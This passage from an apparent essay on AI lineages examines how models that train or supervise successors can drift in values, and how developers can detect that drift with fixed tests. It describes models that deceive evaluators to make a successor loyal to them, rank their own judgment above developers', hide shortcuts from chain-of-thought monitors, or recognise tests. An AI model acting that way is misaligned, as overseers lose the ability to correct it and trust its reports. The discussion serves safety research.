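| 0.2 | 11.5 | −1.5 | +7.7 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 50 |

If half the correction carries over to unchecked tasks, removing exactly 10 points would make the model's reports on checked tasks perfect but leave them 5 points too high on the others, for an average harm of 12.5. Removing 12 points would make the reports 2 points too low on checked tasks and 4 points too high on the others, which reduces the average harm to 10.

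An agent that adapts its conduct more closely to each situation is more flexible and has a lower *s*. The table shows that this flexibility is worse for the developers when the same fault exists in places they can't check, because the agent learns to be accurate only under supervision. Flexibility helps if the fault occurs only on the checked tasks. Developers could then correct a fully flexible agent without affecting its other work, whereas the best correction for an inflexible one would be 5 points, and it would still overstate some results while starting to understate others.

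Over-correction is sometimes unwise. If harm were proportional to the error and half of the correction carried over, the best correction in this example would be exactly 10. If training on checked tasks made the model boast more elsewhere to make up for lost credit, developers should correct it by less than 10. They would need to measure how much a correction carries over before relying on over-correction.

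A successor that learns from the model's reports on checked tasks will inherit the excessive modesty that developers introduced to fix a different problem. A more capable successor will probably also be better at recognising when developers can check its work, so a correction that carried over well to unchecked work in one generation may carry over poorly in the next.

### Whose values a supervisor model passes on

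Developers may write a specification and ask a supervisor model to train its successor to follow it, but the supervisor has tendencies of its own. The experiments with owls and number lists show that a preference can pass to a student even if nobody asked for it. A strict judge likewise taught its student to withhold facts about a whole category of places. In the cheese experiment, however, the written explanation determined what the model learned from identical examples. How much the specification and the supervisor's tendencies each influence the successor likely depends on the value being taught and the training method.

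Researchers could measure how much a specification and a supervisor's own leaning each affect students by giving the same two specifications to a naturally cautious supervisor and a naturally confident one. Suppose that under a specification that favours caution, the cautious supervisor's students hedge in 70% of their answers and the confident supervisor's students in 60%, while under one that favours confidence, the figures are 40% and 30%. The specification would then account for a difference of 30 percentage points and the supervisor's leaning for 10.

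A successor that learns directly from the specification depends less on the supervisor's grades. The supervisor still has influence if models write the documents that explain the specification, because their biases may affect which parts they stress.

A supervisor might also pass on its own values deliberately. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a large set of multiple-choice questions for language models. One question, inspired by the scenario *AI 2027*, tells the model that it is designing its successor. The model can make the successor adopt the goals in the official specification, even if the model's own preferences then disappear, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's values and deceive the evaluators about this.

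The study trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, varying only what they learned about AI. Two of them received extra documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The documents took forms such as news articles, lectures and science fiction. The scores below are averages over all the questions in each group, which also cover deception, flattery and the pursuit of power:

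| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers based the extra documents on the article questions, averaging more than 2,000 documents per question, so a model could do well on those questions by remembering similar stories. They wrote no documents for the textbook questions, which makes the fall from 40% to 6% there more impressive. The benefit also persisted after further training as a chatbot. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, versus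 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

A good answer to the successor question is harder to interpret. The bad option combines loyalty to the model's own values with deception, so a model might reject it only because of the deception. A fairer test of loyalty would let the model openly ask its developers to preserve some of its values. The question also treats the official specification as the right standard, which is sensible if developers may have given the model bad values, but less so if the specification itself is bad.

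Choosing well in hypothetical cases may not carry over to action either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the result with a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

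On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the copies worked as agents on tasks that tempted them to cheat or secretly break rules, their average scores did not differ significantly.

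OpenAI used fewer documents and added them only after pretraining. Timing alone probably doesn't explain the disappointing result, because Tice and colleagues found that adding documents during the last 10% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. The long training in reasoning may have weakened the effect, or the documents may mainly teach a model how to answer questions about fictional AI systems. Either way, developers shouldn't assume that a model that gives the right answer about its successor would act on that answer while writing the successor's training data. They could test this by asking the model to write training data for a small model, under a specification that conflicts with one of the larger model's known preferences, and measuring whether the small model picks up the specification or the preference.

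### Models that revise their own principles

*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people from harm more diligently. They also gave more weight to the wellbeing of users and society than to that of the company that created them.

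This is encouraging, because a model inclined to weaken its principles had the chance. But an edited document is a statement of values, and scientists' survey answers show how far statements can differ from conduct. Models have also learned from human writing that AI should be honest and protect people, so they might add such rules regardless of how they would act under pressure. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems, since different companies' models learn from similar text and tend to make similar mistakes.

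The change in priorities is the most interesting result for a lineage. A model that ranks its own view of what is good for society above its developers' instructions could use that ranking to resist correction, even though many people would agree that society's wellbeing should come before a company's and might call the edit an improvement. Whether the edit is safe depends on what the model does when it and its developers disagree about what benefits society. Researchers could train successors on the original and edited documents and compare how they behave in such disagreements.

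### Whether alignment is easier for AI systems than for people

If models come to direct the training of their successors, they may worry, as people do, about how hard it is to give a successor the right values. Some people find this reassuring because they think a capable AI system would notice the difficulty and slow down or refuse to build a successor.

frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, thinks this could happen but offers reasons why it might not. One is that AI systems may have "wider" values, meaning that they would be satisfied with a larger range of outcomes. People are comfortable only within a narrow range of temperatures, while robots can work across a much wider one. Similarly, people might regard a future as dreadful if it had nearly everything they cared about but lacked one essential thing, such as conscious experience. An AI system might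 accept many such futures, so its successor's values wouldn't have to match its own as closely.

This is an argument from analogy, and nobody has measured how wide a range of values an AI system would accept. But if AI systems would accept a wider range than people, the difference could matter a great deal. Suppose that values move one unit up or down a scale at random in each generation, so that after *n* generations they are typically about √*n* units from where they began. If people can accept a change of 2 units and AI systems can accept 10, a typical lineage reaches the people's limit after about 4 generations and the AI systems' limit after about 100. Between those points, people would typically find the values unacceptable, but the AI systems would have no reason of their own to stop the drift.

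If each model compared its successor only with itself, it might never have reason to reject that successor. Each step would be one unit, well within the 10 the model could accept, however far the lineage had moved from the values people first gave it.

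## Checking each generation for drift

Developers can catch slow movement of this kind only if they keep the first model and go back to it. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Before training, define the value, write a test for it and decide what result will stop the chain.
2. Score the first model.
3. Score every successor on the same test, and compare it with the first model as well as with its predecessor.
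4. Repeat the test in other settings, with different system prompts and kinds of task.
5. Compare what the model writes about its conduct with what it does, and with measurements of its activations.
6. If a result crosses the limit, train nothing further from that model until someone has found the cause.

### Fixing the test before training

Suppose the value is honesty about failed work. Developers could write 300 programming tasks, each with two contradictory requirements, so that no program can satisfy both. A model passes a task if its final report admits the failure.

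The tasks should be impossible because successors get better at solving hard ones. If developers used tasks that were merely hard, the first model might fail 300 of them and a later one only 30. The later model would have 30 chances to admit a failure, and if it admitted 90% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points. However, a capable successor may recognise an impossible task as a test.

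The grader has to stay the same too. If the newest model always does the grading, the grading standard can drift along with the models. When developers have to replace a grader, they can have the new one regrade old transcripts and count how many verdicts change. They should also store the first model so that they can run it on tests nobody had thought of when they trained it, which is impossible with a mentor who has died.

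A good test loses much of its value if developers also use it to steer training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises this objection to Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude 4. The company ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. nostalgebraist infers that it kept training until the model passed enough of them. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests, whether or not it is well aligned.

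Luck alone can make a snapshot's score misleadingly high. If 20 snapshots would each admit failure 85% of the time in the long run, the highest score among them on a test of 300 tasks will average about 89%. Developers therefore need a second set of tasks that they never use for training or for choosing between snapshots.

### Why small losses go unnoticed

Suppose the first model admits failure on 90% of the 300 tasks, and each successor does 2 points worse than its predecessor. If two models score *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* tasks each, the 95% margin on the difference is

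margin = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

For scores of 90% and 88%, the margin of error is about 5 points, so a 2-point loss looks like noise. If each generation loses another 2 points, every loss looks like noise, but after ten of them the score has fallen from 90% to 70%.

A comparison with the predecessor has only about a one-in-ten chance of crossing the margin at any given step. Developers might well see one alarm in ten generations, but they could easily dismiss it when the other nine comparisons looked fine. Comparing each model with the first one works much better, because the losses add up:

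| Generation after the first | True score | Loss since the first model | 95% margin | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 points | 5.0 points | 12% |
| 3 | 84% | 6 points | 5.4 points | 59% |
| 5 | 80% | 10 points | 5.7 points | 93% |
| 10 | 70% | 20 points | 6.2 points | over 99% |

To detect a single 2-point step, developers need a much larger test. For an 80% chance of detection, the number of tasks per model is

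*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which comes to about 3,800. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce this. If the successor newly fails 5% of the tasks and newly passes 3%, the net loss is still 2 points, but about 1,600 tasks are enough.

Comparing each model with its predecessor is still useful because it helps locate the step that caused the damage. It can also reveal a loss that a comparison with the first model misses. If honesty rose from 90% to 96% and then fell back to 90%, the latest model would match the first, even though its own training had made it less honest than its predecessor.

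### Deciding what stops the chain

A rule such as "stop if there is a significant loss" rewards developers for running small tests, which rarely detect one. It is safer to continue only if the test rules out a loss larger than some tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 points below the first model, only about half of unchanged successors would pass a test of 300 tasks, but about 96% would pass a test of 1,000. A successor that had lost 5 points would pass either test about 2.5% of the time.

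Developers should measure the tolerance from the first model, since ten permitted losses of 5 points each would add up to 50.

Even a 2.5% error rate adds up over a long chain. If 20 successors were each 5 points below the first model, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) deals with a similar problem in programs that modify themselves. The original Gödel machine, an older theoretical design, changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The statistical version replaces the proof with a test, and all the tests share one error budget. If the budget is 5%, the first test might use half of it, the second a quarter, and so on, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement stays below 5%.

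Under this scheme, however, later tests need stronger evidence. The tenth test can have an error rate of at most about 0.005%, so it needs nearly three times as many tasks as the first to have the same chance of approving a real improvement. The guarantee covers only the objective that the developers specified. The paper's short demonstration shows that the procedure runs, but it doesn't test whether the error rate holds over a long chain.

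Developers should write down how much drift they will accept before they know the result, for the same reason that scientists register hypotheses in advance. A company that has just spent a lot of money on a successor has a strong incentive to explain away a bad score.

### An attempt to measure drift from the first model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitor that compares each version of a system with the original. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four kinds of change:

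index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The meaning score is the distance between numerical representations of the old and new responses. The distribution score measures how far the whole range of recent responses has moved. The structure score covers features such as length, lists and blocks of code, and the vocabulary score compares how often each word appears. The researchers fitted the weight of each score in the index to examples that people had labelled as showing drift or not. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44, if a response breaks all of a set of explicit constraints, or if a statistical forecast suggests that earlier gains are likely to disappear.

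They tried the monitor on Qwen3-8B with 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 rounds of improvement per task. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The system never broke a constraint in programming or mathematics, but it committed 170 violations in truthfulness, more than half of which were fabrications.

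Truthfulness improved least and caused all the violations, which is worrying because it is the closest of the three to a value. However, the experiment is weak evidence about lineages, because no model trained another. Each "improved model" was the same model with a new prompt containing feedback on its last answer. Sahoo and colleagues also ran no comparison without the safeguards, so nobody can tell how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper also gives the share of tasks on which quality stabilized as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

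More seriously, the index measures changes in text, which can be a poor guide to changes in values. Suppose a model used to report "two tests failed" and now falsely reports "all tests passed". The two sentences are short and similar, so the four changes might be 0.05 for meaning, 0.05 for distribution, 0 for structure and 0.10 for vocabulary. The index would be about 0.05, far below the limit. If the model instead started listing every failure in detail, the changes might be 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.6. The index would be about 0.445, and the monitor would stop the model even though it had become more forthcoming.

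Measuring drift from the first model is still sound, and developers can do it with a direct test of honesty. But as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, comparing later models with the first can't reveal a fault that the first model already had.

### Testing in more than one setting

A model may behave well in the one setting developers test but have a trait that appears only in another, as with the students that mentioned owls only under their usual system prompt. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a study of how fine-tuning affects Google's models, used several settings. The researchers gave models single prompts that called for a decision, harmless requests that looked harmful, and requests that were harmful. They also asked models to speed up a program in an environment where they could cheat, and ran automatic graders over models' responses to 50,000 real users' prompts.

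Real prompts are valuable because a model has little reason to think they are a test. But misconduct is rare in ordinary use, and the researchers warn that the graders probably flagged many responses by mistake. Suppose one response in 1,000 is dishonest, and the grader catches all of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 550 of the 50,000 responses, only 50 of them correctly. If dishonesty doubled, the total would rise only to about 600. People therefore need to read a sample of the flagged responses from each generation instead of relying on the total.

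All these tests look for faults that somebody has thought of. Quintin Pope, in a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, proposes a comparison that could also reveal changes nobody suspected. Developers would collect many conversations from a model and its successor, have a computer sort them into groups by content, and ask another model to label each group. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the successor, its training might have made it more positive about geese.

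The method can mislead. Two groups of texts may both come mostly from the successor, one labelled "negative statements about geese" and the other containing both praise and criticism of geese. The computer may also sort texts by trivial quirks of phrasing. The method is best used to suggest new tests, which developers can then run on both the successor and the stored first model.

### When words improve and conduct gets worse

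Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

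If 100 shortcuts became 126, the number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, and a developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large one. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty is probably the cause, although the evidence comes from a single small run.

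Such an error would be especially harmful in a lineage of models. If the model wrote training data for its successor, the data would pair solutions that took shortcuts with reasoning that looked innocent. A filter that searched the reasoning for admissions of shortcuts would let the worst examples through.

Anthropic, like Google, has made this kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward calculation when Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A comparison between two models that share an error may show no change, which is another reason to keep an older model as the reference.

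Letting graders read a model's reasoning during training doesn't inevitably damage that reasoning. OpenAI found that this had happened in some of its training, and published evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Developers can protect themselves by keeping at least one measure of conduct, such as test logs, that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. Questionnaires are a poor substitute because a model choosing between four answers about a dilemma has different information and options from an agent that meets the same dilemma halfway through a long task.

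A model's remarks about being tested call for the same caution, because a model that can take shortcuts without mentioning them may also notice a test without mentioning it. Claude 4 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, but nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic measured how often this happened in only one of its evaluations, by counting the model's spontaneous comments.

Measuring a model's activations can help when its words and conduct disagree, or when both look suspiciously good. These measurements have the same limits as in the owl experiment, where the probe needed examples of models known to have the trait. Developers should avoid training a model to produce good probe readings, since it could learn to produce them while keeping the fault, as Google's model did with its reasoning.

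### Chains in which each model supervises the next

People can't read everything a large model produces, so companies may have each model supervise a stronger one, which then supervises the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed. It rates models with Elo scores, a chess system in which a player 400 points ahead is expected to win about ten games out of eleven. It uses four games as stand-ins for real supervision.

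Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Smaller gaps between models make each step safer but require more steps. For example, suppose the first overseer has an even chance of supervising the final model directly. Under the study's formula, if its skill and the final model's rise equally fast with general ability, and the total gap is 400 points, the results are as follows:

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
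|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work better than either one or four. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success across a 400-point gap ranged from about 9% to 52% in the four games, and it was lower for larger gaps. The chance was highest for debate between models, because judges improved as their general ability increased, while more capable debaters did not become harder to supervise.

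These figures are more useful as a warning than as a forecast for any real company. The games are much simpler than real work, and the researchers made the test deliberately severe by instructing the stronger models to defeat supervision. The calculation also assumes that one failure ruins the chain, because the model that escaped proper supervision becomes the next overseer. Testing every generation against the first model gives developers more chances to notice the failure.

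### Outside checks in science and in AI

Science doesn't leave this work to mentors either. A mentor who looks at raw data may prevent some misconduct, but rivals also repeat experiments and strangers review papers. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists four ways in which scientists arrive at truths that nobody knew before, and matches each with a way of training AI:

| In science | Nearest counterpart in AI training |
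|---|---|
| Outcomes: an idea solves a practical problem or predicts an experiment | Rewarding results that a program or experiment can check |
| Peer review: researchers judge one another's work | Rewarding answers that a grader model or the judge of a debate prefers |
| Good-faith work: people who care about a problem spend years on it and share even their failures | Giving a model a long time to work on a problem, then training it on what it learned |
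| Markets: people bet on an idea before the outcome is known | Training models to forecast, then rewarding ideas that would change the forecasts |

Hubinger thinks good-faith work accounts for much of scientific progress. He is sceptical of peer review because whole disciplines have learned to produce results that please reviewers but fail to replicate. Judging people by outcomes also has a weakness, because it rewards them for making discoveries but not for sharing them.

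He proposed these as methods of training, but they also suggest ways to check a successor. Test logs supply outcomes. Outside evaluators can act as peer reviewers, as Redwood Research did for OpenAI, and they are most useful when they write tests that the company hasn't seen. In a market, forecasters could predict each successor's honesty score before the test. If they expected 88% and the model scored 97%, developers should investigate the high score as they would a low one, because the model may have learned to recognise the test.

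Good-faith work is the hardest to reproduce because it assumes the honesty that developers want to check. Some people with research experience replied to Hubinger that the rest of science also relies on this assumption. They thought that scientific institutions do little to make anyone honest, and that science works because it attracts and selects people who care unusually strongly about truth and will work hard for little immediate reward. One recalled having to delete a paper's admission that the team had chosen a chemical because the alternative was expensive. These are anecdotes, but they fit the simulation in which careful laboratories lost out to careless ones.

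If the reply is right, AI developers should put more effort into choosing which models may supervise others. Suppose 80 of 100 candidate models are honest, and a test passes 95% of the honest ones and 30% of the others. The test would pass 76 honest models and 6 dishonest ones, raising the honest share from 80% to 93%. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise it to about 98%. But if the six dishonest models passed because they could recognise a test, they might all pass the second one too. Developers would also need a fresh test for the chosen model's successors, because they have already used the first two for selection.

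Another reply asked how Hubinger's list could work in philosophy, which has few experiments and no markets. The same difficulty applies to values such as kindness, which developers can't check using logs. They could instead show answers from the first and latest models to people who had no part in building either, without revealing which is which. If these judges consistently preferred the first model's answers, the developers would have a reason to stop. If they preferred the newer ones, the change might be an improvement, and the developers could openly revise the standard for later generations.
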